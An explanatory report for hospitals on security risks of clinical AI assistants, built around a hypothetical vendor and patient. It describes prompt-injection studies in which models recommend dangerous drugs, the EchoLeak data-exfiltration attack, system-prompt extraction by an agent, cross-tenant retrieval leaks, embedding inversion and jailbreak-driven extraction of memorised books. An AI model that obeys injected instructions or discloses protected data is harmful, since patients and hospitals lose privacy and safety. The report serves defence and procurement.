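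None of these models was fit to read scans alone, since the best missed one cancer in six even without an attack. Every image showed a cancer, so the experiment could not test whether injected text also causes false alarms. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) found that it does, in tests of four models on 100 clips of surgery and endoscopy. In a case study on bleeding, an overlay falsely reporting bleeding cut Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy on ten clips without bleeding from 70% to 3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most resistant, but text injection still lowered its accuracy across all tasks from 80% to 45%. An overlay made to look like ordinary device information misled OpenAI's o4-mini-high as often as a conspicuous one did.

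### Injected treatment advice

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025), published in *JAMA Network Open* in December 2025, tested whether injection could make a chatbot recommend dangerous treatment. It used 12 scenarios, each a six-turn conversation in which a simulated patient describes a complaint, asks for treatment and later asks whether the advice is safe. At the third turn, the researchers' software added hidden text to the patient's message. This text used the patient's details to promote a product in the less dangerous scenarios and cited invented guidelines or meta-analyses in the most dangerous ones. The products included red ginseng, a herbal remedy, for a patient passing blood; the opioid oxycodone for a tension headache; and thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy.

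The researchers ran every scenario three times with the injection and three times without it on each of three small models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. This produced 108 injected dialogues and 108 controls. At turn 4, where the model gives its main recommendation, the injection succeeded in 102 of the 108 injected dialogues (94.4%). GPT-4o-mini and Gemini gave the unsafe advice in all of their injected dialogues, and Claude 3 Haiku did so in 30 of 36. The controls produced four unsafe recommendations.

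At turn 6, the unsafe recommendation persisted in 69.4% of all injected dialogues, but in only 38.9% of those with Claude 3 Haiku. The attack does not account for all of this persistence. In the opioid scenarios, the recommendation persisted in 50.0% of injected dialogues, but 27.8% of control replies at the same turn also contained mildly inappropriate recommendations.

The researchers then tried the thalidomide scenario on three larger models, with a refined attack that placed the hidden text in the patient's opening message. It succeeded in five of five runs each on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four of five on Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of the control runs produced the recommendation.

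The article gives inconsistent counts of injected dialogues by level of harm. The methods list four high-harm scenarios and five extreme-harm scenarios, with nine injected dialogues each, which makes 36 high-harm and 45 extreme-harm dialogues. The results give 45 for high harm and 36 for extreme. The error probably matters little, because only six injections failed, all with Claude 3 Haiku. Three were in the thalidomide scenario, which the methods class as extreme, and apparently three were in the scenarios that offered oxycodone for a cough, which the methods class as high. On that classification, the success rates would be 91.7% for high harm and 93.3% for extreme, whereas the published rates are 93.3% and 91.7%.

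A more serious problem is what the 94.4% success rate measures. Red ginseng was the target in 45 of the 102 successes, and persuading a chatbot to suggest a herbal remedy is much easier than persuading it to suggest thalidomide. The 108 dialogues also came from only 12 scenarios, so they are weak evidence of how the models would handle other scenarios.

The larger models were tested on only one scenario. An attack that works half the time would succeed in all five runs in about one in 32 such tests, so the result shows that this attack could defeat GPT-5 but gives only a loose estimate of how often. The larger models also can't be compared with the small ones, because the refined attack differed from the one used on the small models. Newer models have since replaced all six.

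The hidden text was also in the patient's own message. Developers train models to do what the user asks and to give less weight to instructions in documents. The experiment therefore represents an attack by a malicious browser extension fairly well, but poorly represents one through a referral letter containing hidden instructions.

### Evidence on documents and on newer models

*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) tested 13 openly available models with attacks placed either in the user's question or in a retrieved document. The rate of severely harmful answers ranged from 64.2% to 98.5% across models when the attack was in the question, and from 1.6% to 64.1% when it was in a document. Document attacks therefore seem weaker, but the comparison is rough because the two sets used different medical questions. The rates are also probably too high, because a judge model scored the answers and more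 than a quarter of its scores were unreadable and were counted as the worst outcome. Document attacks still led every model to give at least moderately harmful answers at a rate of 53.1% or more.

By October 2026, no one appears to have published an exact repeat of the *JAMA Network Open* experiment on newer models. The closest test is *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026), which added one false medical claim, containing no commands, to each of 10,932 multiple-choice questions and counted how often a model dropped an answer it had previously got right. The 11 model configurations dropped an average of 51.5% of their correct answers. GPT-5.4 dropped 36.1% at a medium reasoning setting, and Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped 65.0% at a high one. Gemini had scored slightly better on the original questions, so a hospital can't infer a model's resistance to false context from its exam results.

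Claims attributed to an authority, such as a guideline or a discharge note, succeeded 69.5% of the time. The average success rate fell to 18.7% when the model saw false claims for all the wrong options alongside a true statement supporting the right one. This suggests that a forged letter does the most harm when little else in the chart contradicts it. The rates may be somewhat inflated, because clinicians who checked a sample found that the original answer clearly remained correct in only 84.3% of items. In the rest, changing the answer might have been reasonable.

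According to HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026), researchers at Mount Sinai added one invented recommendation, such as cold milk for a patient with a bleeding oesophagus, to each of a set of real hospital discharge summaries. The nine models they tested frequently repeated such false or unsafe advice.

### Assistants that can act

If a model has tools, an injected instruction can make it take harmful actions as well as give bad answers. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a public competition they ran to measure this risk with several AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes. Entrants wrote text for one place that an AI agent would read, such as an email, a file or a web page. To win, they generally had to get the agent to take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in its reply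 to the user.

The 464 entrants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are far below the 94.4% in the *JAMA Network Open* study partly because they count every attempt, including early and clumsy ones, whereas that study used attacks prepared in advance. A low rate per attempt offers limited protection against someone who can keep trying. Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, and the attacks that beat it worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time.

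The entrants could see the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages that an attacker who hides instructions in a letter would lack. The organisers therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to one turn. Only some of the scenarios involved health care.

EchoLeak is a well-documented prompt injection attack that could take data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, a commercial assistant that answers employees' questions from their email and files. In January 2025 the security company Aim Labs found that an outsider could plant instructions in an ordinary email to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents, and its answer would then cause the employee's software to send confidential content to the attacker's server. The employee did not have to click on anything.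 Microsoft's injection detector, link filter and restrictions on outside addresses all failed to stop the attack.

TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* explains that Copilot stays within the user's permissions. EchoLeak worked within them too, since the employee was allowed to read the files and Copilot was allowed to fetch them for her. The attack succeeded because the control over where the content could go next failed.

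Aim Labs reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft finished repairing it on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure on 11 June. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. It said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers did not need to act, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. This is only partly reassuring for a hospital, because customers could not fix the flaw themselves and for some four months did not know about it. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft also began removing certain links and images from outside content, and reportedly let customers restrict Copilot's use of outside messages.

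After that repair, Microsoft disclosed another flaw in the same product in a 2026 advisory. The flaw let an unauthorised attacker obtain information over a network, and Microsoft had again fixed it before disclosing it.

### Defences that lower the odds

Corvane's cheapest option is to put markers around the clinic's letter and tell the model to treat the text between them as information only. Sakib and colleagues tested this and several other defences on 591 medical exam questions, each with a passage planted in the patient's record to support a wrong answer. They ran the tests on MDAgents, a system in which several copies of a model may discuss a case before answering, and built it on two different models. The table shows how often the attack changed a correct answer to the attacker's choice.

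| Defence | Success on Qwen3.8-27B (%) | Success on Llama-3.3-70B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8 | 60.9 |
| Markers around the record | 27.8 | 62.0 |
| Warning in the prompt | 18.7 | 61.1 |
| PromptGuard 2, a detector | 18.7 | 36.3 |
| PromptArmor, which removes suspect text | 15.0 | 23.9 |
| Checking claims against findings | 3.7 | 7.4 |

Markers did not help, and discussion among several copies of the model was not a reliable protection either. With Llama, the attack succeeded more often against the group than against a single model, where it succeeded 52.2% of the time. Every copy reads the same poisoned record, so they tend to agree on the same wrong answer.

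A detector can stop only the attacks it recognises. Against the best existing defence for each type of attack, the two types that gave the model commands failed completely, but a note citing the consensus of a specialist team still succeeded in 31% of cases on Qwen and 44% on Llama. Detection also has a drawback, because a record that PromptGuard 2 flagged got no answer at all in this test.

The last row of the table is the researchers' own method. One model sorts the sentences of the record into findings, such as symptoms and test results, and judgments, such as diagnoses and recommendations. If any judgment supports the system's answer, another check compares each judgment with the findings alone. The software then removes the judgments that the findings don't support and has the system decide again. Accuracy on clean records hardly changed. The method works because a model that has followed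 a planted passage usually rejects it when asked to check it separately (84% to 89% of such cases).

This is the most promising result for protecting the answer itself, but it comes from exam questions, where the findings are clearly stated and usually determine the answer. The protection was also weaker on free-text advice. On a set of poisoned documents from MPIB, the rate of at least moderately harmful answers from MDAgents on Llama fell only from 33.3% to 19.9%. A forged laboratory result is a further problem because it would count as a finding and so support the attacker's claim.

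### Limits that hold when the model fails

Ordinary software enforces permission checks and network rules regardless of what the model has read. These controls cannot prevent an injection from succeeding, but if the software has no bugs, they can guarantee that it won't have certain consequences.

The principle of least privilege means giving each part of a system only the access it needs for its task. Suppose the clinic's letter contains a hidden instruction to gather patient data and send it out, and Corvane's model follows it. The data the letter's author receives will depend on what Corvane has connected to the model.

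| What the assistant can read and send | Worst leak the letter could cause |
|---|---|
| Every chart at both hospitals, through one master login, with messages to any address | Data on patients of Eastgate and Fenwick |
| Every chart at Eastgate, with messages to any address | Data on any Eastgate patient |
| Charts that Dr Lind may open, with messages to any address | Data on any patient whose chart she may open |
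| Mr Hale's chart only, with messages to any address | Mr Hale's data |
| Mr Hale's chart only, with no way to send anything out | None through the assistant |

The model and the letter are the same in every row, and the attack always succeeds. Fenwick's patients are at risk only in the first row, where Corvane, for convenience, gave its software one login for both hospitals. Separate logins would protect them even if every defence at Eastgate failed, provided the record systems correctly checked which stored records each login could access.

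With the assistant restricted to one chart, Dr Lind could no longer ask it which of her patients have worsening kidney function. Corvane could offer that search separately, over laboratory values alone, so that the assistant never reads an outside letter while it has access to many charts. Dziemian and colleagues likewise recommend designs that keep untrusted text from steering an agent's actions. Corvane's software could select the records and tools needed for Dr Lind's question before the model reads the letter, and block access to any others afterwards.

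Removing the "send email" button is not enough to block outbound traffic. EchoLeak needed no such tool, because displaying an answer was enough to make the user's software contact another server. The safest rule is to load nothing from outside when displaying an answer and to show links as plain text. A list of approved addresses is weaker, because an approved service may pass data on, which is how EchoLeak got around Microsoft's list. Web search can also leak data, because search queries leave the hospital and can contain patient data.

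Human confirmation applies to actions that the assistant is supposed to take. Goh and colleagues give the example of a discharge assistant that drafts instructions and prepares medication changes, but needs a clinician's approval before it updates the medication list or places a referral. This ensures that a person sees the change, though a tired doctor may still approve it without noticing a wrong dose. Ordinary software should therefore read the exact change from the pending order and show it on the approval screen, because an injection can also falsify a summary written by the model.

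In the case in the last row of the table, the letter can still do harm because it may lead to a wrong answer about Mr Hale. For instance, Dr Lind may be told that the outside clinic has already ruled out a drug reaction. No limit on access or traffic would catch that error. Corvane can make the answer show which statements come from the letter and which come from Eastgate's own results. Dr Lind can then check the results herself and ring the clinic about the statements from the letter.

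## Leaks of system prompts and stored records

A service can also give data to the wrong person when nobody has planted an instruction. Corvane keeps its system prompt, searchable copies of patient notes and past conversations outside the model's weights. The model may repeat this text to a user who should not see it, or ordinary software may send it to the wrong hospital.

### Why a model repeats its system prompt

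A language model writes its answer a word or part of a word at a time, and each piece depends on everything in the context. Much of its usefulness comes from copying text from that context. When the assistant's answer to Dr Lind gives Mr Hale's potassium last Tuesday as 5.9, the model has copied the figure from a laboratory report, and it can copy Corvane's two pages of instructions in the same way. Corvane can instruct or train the model not to quote a text, but it can't make quoting impossible while still letting the model use the text.

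Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, tested 363 models from OpenRouter, a company that sells access to models from many developers. They gave each model a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an instruction never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent steered by a researcher then tried to get each model to print the code. It succeeded with 296 models, or 86% of those that answered, while 17 could not be reached. The attack took little human effort. In one stretch of about five and a half hours, the agent worked alone and got the code from 59 more models.

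A model counted as leaking if one attempt succeeded, however many had failed. The code was also meaningless, and a model might be less likely to reveal a password or a patient's name. On the other hand, the researchers counted only answers that contained the exact code, so they missed any partial or disguised leaks. An ordinary text filter that blocked answers containing the code would therefore have stopped every leak they counted, though an attacker could then ask for the code in another form. More than half of the successes involved a language other than English, partly because of the order in which the agent tried its techniques, but a vendor that tests only in English could still miss such leaks.

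Other studies have reported similar results. Ogundoyin and colleagues, cited by Serpa and colleagues, studied 14,904 custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that users have set up with their own instructions) and found that 92.2% were vulnerable to this kind of extraction. In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, cited by Goh and colleagues, a second round of persuasion raised the average success rate across ten models from 17.7% to 86.2%.

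OWASP, an organisation that catalogues common software weaknesses, notes in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* that even if a system prompt never leaks, attackers can work out many of its rules by using the product and watching what it refuses. It advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control.

Suppose the paragraph that Corvane adds for Eastgate contains a password for the laboratory database and a rule that only psychiatrists may see psychiatric notes. If the paragraph leaks, whoever reads it may be able to log in to the database without using the assistant. The rule about psychiatric notes is of little use to an attacker, but including it is a weakness even if the paragraph never leaks, because it leaves the permission check to a model that users can persuade to break the rule. OWASP considers this the more fundamental fault. Corvane should move the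 password into the software that connects to the database and enforce the psychiatric rule when it retrieves records. A leak would then reveal only Corvane's wording, which would not matter to patients but may matter to a competitor, as in OpenEvidence's lawsuit against Doximity.

Patient data can also end up in a system prompt when a developer pastes in a real clinical note to show the model what format to follow. Because Corvane uses the same two-page prompt for every customer, that note would be in the context of every conversation at both hospitals.

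### How a search returns someone else's record

When Corvane requests Mr Hale's chart from Eastgate's record system, the record system can check permissions itself. But searching years of free-text notes by meaning usually requires a separate index. To build one, software splits each note into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The software stores the embeddings in a vector database, often with the text itself. When Dr Lind asks a question, the software converts it into an embedding too, finds the passages with the closest embeddings and adds their text to the context.

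This search ranks passages by relevance without checking permissions, as *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) emphasises. The index is also a copy, so the permissions in Eastgate's record system don't apply to it unless Corvane copies them too and keeps them up to date.

Suppose Corvane puts notes from Eastgate and Fenwick in one index. Dr Lind asks why Mr Hale's potassium has risen, and the search finds the five passages below. The scores are invented, and a higher score means a closer match.

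| Passage about | Hospital | Score | May Dr Lind open the chart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms Ortiz | Fenwick | 0.91 | No |
| Ms Bell | Eastgate | 0.88 | No |
| Mr Shaw, another of her patients | Eastgate | 0.85 | Yes |
| Mr Hale, new blood-pressure drug | Eastgate | 0.84 | Yes |
| Mr Hale, diet | Eastgate | 0.79 | Yes |

Corvane passes the best two passages to the model. With no filter, these are the notes on Ms Ortiz and Ms Bell. A filter by hospital removes Ms Ortiz's note, so the model gets Ms Bell's and Mr Shaw's. A filter that uses Dr Lind's own permissions also removes Ms Bell's note, leaving Mr Shaw's and one of Mr Hale's. Dr Lind is allowed to see both, so this breaches nobody's privacy, but the assistant might attribute Mr Hale's potassium to a drug that only Mr Shaw takes. To get the two passages that belong in the answer, Corvane must also limit the search to Mr Hale's chart.

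The timing of the filter matters too. If Corvane picks the best two passages first and removes the forbidden ones afterwards, nothing is left. Dr Lind may then read that the notes offer no explanation, although they offer two. Arceo and Narsing measured this effect in a database that could filter only after searching. Their software fetched five times as many passages as it needed, to allow for losses. It found all the relevant passages in an index of 100, but only 10% in an index of 1,000 and 0.2% in an index of 50,000. They recommend databases that filter during the search.

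The main experiment tested for leaks between three invented tenants with 100 documents each. Without a permission filter, 98% to 100% of searches aimed at another tenant's documents returned at least one forbidden passage, but none did with the filter on. Of 90 prompt injections, 56 or 72 retrieved another tenant's text without the filter, depending on the setup, and none did with it. The filter and its supporting checks added about 19 milliseconds to a search, which a doctor would not notice in an answer that takes several seconds.

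Arceo and Narsing work for Red Hat and tested software that they help to develop. The zero is also to be expected, because a filter that works correctly returns nothing forbidden by definition. The unfiltered figures are more informative. Those searches were deliberate attempts, but in a separate test with closely similar documents, 52% of unfiltered searches leaked. Two hospitals' kidney notes would also be closely similar, so a missing filter could show notes on Fenwick's patients to a doctor who was not looking for them.

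A filter also relies on correct labels. Corvane has to know which tenant Dr Lind belongs to and who owns each document, and a letter about Ms Bell misfiled under Mr Hale will pass every check. The filter must run on Corvane's servers, because a user could tamper with one that runs in the browser. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) suggests giving each tenant a separate vector store. With separate stores, a programmer who forgot the filter could still expose Ms Bell's note to Dr Lind, but not Ms Ortiz's note, which is in another tenant's store.

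A service account with too much access can cause the same leak without any index. If Corvane's software sends Dr Lind's requests under its own account instead of hers, the record system will approve a request for Ms Bell's chart, because Corvane's account can open every chart at Eastgate.

Permissions can also change during a conversation. If Dr Lind hands Mr Hale over to a colleague and loses access to his chart, the passages Corvane retrieved earlier are still in the context. Arceo and Narsing therefore recommend checking permissions at every turn. For patient-facing assistants, Goh and colleagues recommend separate memory for each signed-in user, which would matter when a couple shares a tablet.

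### Why telling the model to keep quiet is not enough

If Corvane skipped the filter and only told the model never to reveal anything about other patients, the model might still do so. The 296 models that printed their secret code had received an equally clear instruction. Even a model that follows the instruction can do harm once it has read Ms Ortiz's note. It may use her drug history to explain Mr Hale's result without naming her. If someone at Eastgate asks about her, a reply that the model can't discuss her records confirms that they exist. Her note may also be in the log of an Eastgate conversation, where Eastgate's administrators can read it.

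An output filter could look for names, but it would have to determine which ones belong in the output. Mr Hale's own chart mentions relatives, referring doctors and perhaps a kidney donor. The permission filter is simpler because it compares labels before the model has read anything, without interpreting the text.

*SoK* (2026) also describes removing names and other identifying details before indexing. This suits a library of teaching cases but not a chart assistant, which has to identify which notes are Mr Hale's.

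### What a thief can recover from embeddings

A stolen vector database may contain the original notes, which the thief can read directly. If it contains only embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the notes, the thief can turn them back into text through embedding inversion, which some organisations assume is impossible. One model guesses the text from its embedding. Software then converts the guess into an embedding, and a second model uses the difference between the two embeddings to correct the guess. The conversion and correction repeat until the embeddings stop getting closer or the process reaches a set limit.

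In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tried to reconstruct 800 health-related instructions, each 60 to 80 characters long, from their embeddings. With at most five corrections, they recovered 47.4% of the texts exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces, from embeddings made by an OpenAI model. They recovered 31.6% for a Mistral model and 14.8% for an older open model. Training the attack on the OpenAI model took about 62 hours on five graphics processors, which a small company or university group could manage.

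The instructions covered health topics, such as questions about symptoms, and their repetitive wording may have made them easier to guess. For general instructions, the rate with the OpenAI model was 24.5%. The researchers did not test clinical notes or measure how often the attack recovered names, dates or doses, so a hospital can't use the results to estimate what share of its patients a thief could identify. The percentages are not an upper limit, however. Elaasar and Lopes note that Morris and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2023, exactly recovered 92% of 32-token texts (roughly two dozen words each) in their strongest setting.

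Attackers may not need to train a new inversion model for each embedding model. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) describes a method that works without this training and reports a leakage rate above 80% for sensitive information in a collection of company emails. *ALGEN* (2025) describes another method that needs only a few texts paired with their embeddings.

Adding random noise to embeddings makes inversion harder, but it does so by distorting the meaning that the search relies on. Multiplying every embedding by a secret number doesn't help, according to *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026), because a thief can undo it by rescaling each embedding to a standard length. It is safer to protect the vector database as strictly as the notes. A buyer should check that the vendor does so, since early releases of several vector databases had no login,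 according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

### Misrouted answers, weak walls and open databases

Some leaks come from faults in the surrounding server software rather than from the model or the search. On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw titles from other users' chat histories. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* explains that its servers kept account data in a cache, which they reached through a shared pool of connections. If a server cancelled a request before reading the answer, the answer could stay in the connection and go to the next user's request. Usually the data were of the wrong type and caused an error, but when the type matched, the server displayed them as though they belonged to the new user.

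The fault was in open-source software, but a change that OpenAI made at 1 a.m. that day greatly increased the number of cancelled requests. Over the next nine hours, the fault may have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active. The first message of a new conversation may also have been visible to another user. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the fault and added a check that cached data belong to the user who requested them. Corvane could similarly compare the tenant labels on the data and the request just before it sends any answer. This would catch a misrouted record whatever the cause.

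The best-documented health-care example is Microsoft's Azure Health Bot, a platform on which health organisations build virtual assistants. Breachproof's *Lethal Injection* (2024) describes how its researchers used an ordinary customer account to read another customer's connection data, because the server did not properly check an identifier in their request. The platform also let customers run their own code in a sandbox on shared machines. *Lethal Injection* reports that the researchers could escape the sandbox, take full control of the bot's server and read secrets from its memory. Microsoft responded by replacing the sandbox and giving each customer a separate container, an isolated environment for running software.

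Separate containers don't protect customers from a fault in the systems that manage all the containers. In June 2024 the security company Tenable found that the feature for connecting a bot to outside data could reach an internal Microsoft service and obtain access tokens, which software presents in place of a password. According to Tenable's *Compromising Microsoft's AI Healthcare Chatbot Service*, these tokens gave access to a list of hundreds of resources belonging to other customers. The researchers stopped as soon as they saw this, so, as SecurityWeek reported, they did not establish exactly what data were exposed. Microsoft fixed the flaw within 15 days of the report, according to the timeline in Tenable's *Microsoft Azure Health Bot Server-Side Request Forgery (Data Connection Endpoints)* (2024), which doesn't show how long the flaw had existed.

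The same kind of flaw appeared in the product the following year. STAR Labs' *Azure Health Bot* (2025) lists a vulnerability, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, that a signed-in user with few privileges could use to gain more. Microsoft fixed it and listed it as not exploited. The repeated flaws give hospitals reason to ask a vendor which internal credentials can reach every customer and what stops a customer's request from using them.

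Databases left open by mistake can expose far more text than any of these flaws. In February 2026, a security researcher reported that Chat & Ask AI, a general chat app, had set up its database in a way that gave outsiders easy access. Fox News' *Millions of AI chat messages exposed in app data leak* reports his claim that he could reach about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, including questions about suicide. In October 2026, Tech Times' *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* reported that 302.ai, another AI service, had exposed 17.6 million stored files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information. Nobody has confirmed that anyone misused the 302.ai files.

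Chat & Ask AI used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but stored the conversations itself. A hospital that buys a scribe built on OpenAI's API is in a similar position to its users. The scribe company may have arranged zero data retention with OpenAI, which means OpenAI does not store prompts and answers after serving the request. This does not protect the copies the scribe company keeps.

### Which of these faults need a language model

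Most of these incidents could have happened to a service without a language model. A cache fault like OpenAI's could show one online shopper another's order, and an open database exposes appointment lists as readily as chats. Weak sandboxes and accounts with excessive permissions are also old problems. A hospital's security team can ask about them as it would with any other supplier, and it can insist on a test in which one tenant tries to read another's made-up records.

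Repeating text from the context is a risk specific to language models. Conventional software can use a password to open a database without any risk of printing it when a user asks. Similarity search adds another risk. If Corvane looks up a record number that does not exist, it gets nothing, but a similarity search without a cut-off score returns the closest passages, even if they all concern other patients. Embeddings are also a risk because staff who see only columns of numbers may not realise that they are handling patient notes.

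A model can also make an ordinary fault harder to notice. The ChatGPT users who saw unfamiliar titles in their chat history could tell that something was wrong. But if a missing filter puts Ms Ortiz's note in Dr Lind's context, the model may work it into a fluent paragraph about Mr Hale that contains no other name. Even if Ms Ortiz's name appears, Dr Lind may assume the model invented her and not report the leak.

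## Memorised patient data and how it is extracted

Permission filters and separate stores protect the records that Corvane keeps outside its model, but not text memorised in the weights, which every tenant uses. If Corvane had trained the model on notes from Eastgate, someone at Fenwick might get it to reproduce part of a note. No permission check would apply, because Corvane's software would not be retrieving any Eastgate records.

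### What counts as memorised

Training adjusts a model's weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token (a word or part of a word) that came next in each training text. If a long run of tokens becomes probable enough, the model writes out the whole run when given the words before it, even though the weights don't store the training documents as files.

The usual test for memorisation is to give the model the first 50 tokens (the prefix) of a 100-token passage from its training data and check whether it continues with exactly the other 50. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) calls a passage that passes this test "discoverably extractable". The tester already has the passage, so the test measures whether the model can reproduce it, not whether someone without the passage could extract it.

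A correct continuation doesn't prove memorisation. Many chest X-ray reports contain the phrase "no acute cardiopulmonary abnormality", so a model can complete it in a report it has never seen. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, cites a stricter definition, in which memorisation of a record is the model's average score on that record when the training data included it, minus its average score when the training data did not.

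Measuring that difference directly would mean training many models, so researchers usually compare the model with a version from before it was trained on the records, or test it on a text too new to be in its training data. The second method is flawed because a new text may quote older text that the model was trained on. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) notes this problem, having used a 2025 book as a control for Meta's older Llama models.

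Exact matching can also miss real leaks. One of Savine's models reproduced the title of a case report about kidney failure in a newborn whose mother had taken the painkiller nimesulide. A version that ended in "maternal use of nimesulide" instead of "maternal nimesulide use" scored only 54% on the matching scale, although it disclosed the same facts.

### Why one query can miss a leak

The usual test asks once and makes the model choose the most probable token at every step, so the answer is always the same. Hosted services often pick at random among the likelier tokens, and users can ask again. Let p be the probability that one answer reproduces the passage. One answer then misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent answers all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them reproduces it is therefore:

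1 − (1 − p)^n

| Answers sampled | Chance of a leak if p = 0.001 | Chance of a leak if p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

A tester who queries the model once would almost certainly declare either passage safe. Hayes and colleagues give an example where the gap is much smaller and the usual test still fails. Pythia 12B, an openly available model, continued a training passage correctly for 36 tokens, but the next correct token was only its second choice. Because the test took the first choice, the rest of the answer no longer matched the passage. With random sampling from the 40 most likely tokens, the model produced the whole passage 16.2% of the time, so a user would need about six attempts on average.

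A vendor can find such passages without sampling thousands of answers. It can run each passage through its own model once, read off the probability of each token and multiply them to get p. Hayes and colleagues checked this calculation on 250 passages by also generating 1,000 answers for each, and the results agreed. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a framework for privacy audits, includes the same measure and warns that repeated sampling takes far more computation. Corvane could therefore feasibly test every note it had trained on.

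An outside attacker usually can't see these probabilities and has to sample the model's outputs instead. A rate limit caps the number of samples, n, only if it is strict and attackers can't get around it. At 100 requests a day, one account takes a month to collect 3,000 samples, but an attacker with 30 accounts can collect them in a day.

The formula also counts successes that the attacker may not recognise. An attacker who samples 3,000 possible card numbers can try them to see which one works, but has no such check for 3,000 sampled diagnoses for Mr Hale. The correct diagnosis may even appear less often than a wrong one.

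### What makes a passage easier to extract

Duplicated training text is the best-known cause of memorisation, since each copy of a passage changes the model's weights in the same direction. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) reviewed 400 passages that Meditron, a medical model, had memorised and reproduced from its training library of clinical guidelines. Of these, 192 were identical disclaimers.

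Repetition seems to matter less for names. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on 26,306 German discharge summaries from a Munich hospital. The number of times a name occurred in the summaries explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only when the researchers let each example change the weights about ten times as much. Szep and colleagues suspect that the surrounding text and the name's usefulness for the task matter more. Their count also includes names that the model produced in the wrong place. The model may have guessed some of these, which could have obscured the link between repetition and memorisation.

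Larger models memorise more. The version of Meditron with 7 billion parameters (individual weights) reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens for 10.5% of the guideline passages, while the version with 70 billion did so for 21.8%.

Fine-tuning typically makes several passes through a small set of documents. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on hospital records, memorisation had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass. The model's diagnoses kept improving until the seventh pass, when it reproduced text from 7.5% of the records. By the tenth pass, its diagnoses were worse and it reproduced text from 11.6% of the records. A vendor that stops training when the diagnoses are best therefore avoids only the last part of the increase in memorisation.

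Knowing the preceding text also raises p, because a longer prefix leaves fewer plausible continuations. In the Munich tests, success rose sharply as the prefix grew from 25 to 50 tokens and changed little after that.

### Extraction from commercial models

Early work showed that an attacker doesn't need a prefix from the training data. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues generated large amounts of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and picked out the passages to which the model assigned unusually high probability. Because models also assign high probability to repeated phrases, they used a compression program to discard repetitive passages. They found that a model could memorise a text that appeared only once in its training data. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues used a simple, repetitive attack to extract training text from ChatGPT, a finished product with safeguards.

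In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short opening passage and, if it continued correctly, kept asking for more. The table shows their best result for the first Harry Potter book.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Jailbreak attempts needed |
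|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | none |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | none |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 |

GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers used different settings for each model and don't claim that the table ranks the models' safety. They chose mostly books that another model was known to have memorised, but most experiments still recovered 10% or less. Vendors have since replaced all four models, though the procedure still worked on some of them when the researchers checked in December 2025, three months after alerting the companies.

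These results show that refusal training and filters on a finished product don't reliably stop a model from reproducing memorised text, but they don't show that a general model contains patient records. A bestseller is probably in the training data many times, as copies, extracts and quotations, whereas a discharge letter should be there only if someone published it, leaked it or deliberately trained on it.

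Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, a Boston hospital, ran a similar test on GPT4DFCI, its internal assistant built on OpenAI's models. In a two-hour exercise on 18 November 2024, 42 participants made 156 documented attempts to get it to reproduce protected text (Wen, Nalawade and colleagues, *Red Teaming for Generative AI*, 2025). Of the attempts with novels, 23% succeeded, and the tool gave the dedication of a Harry Potter book word for word as well as a few short passages. No attempt succeeded with news articles, scientific papers or clinical notes.

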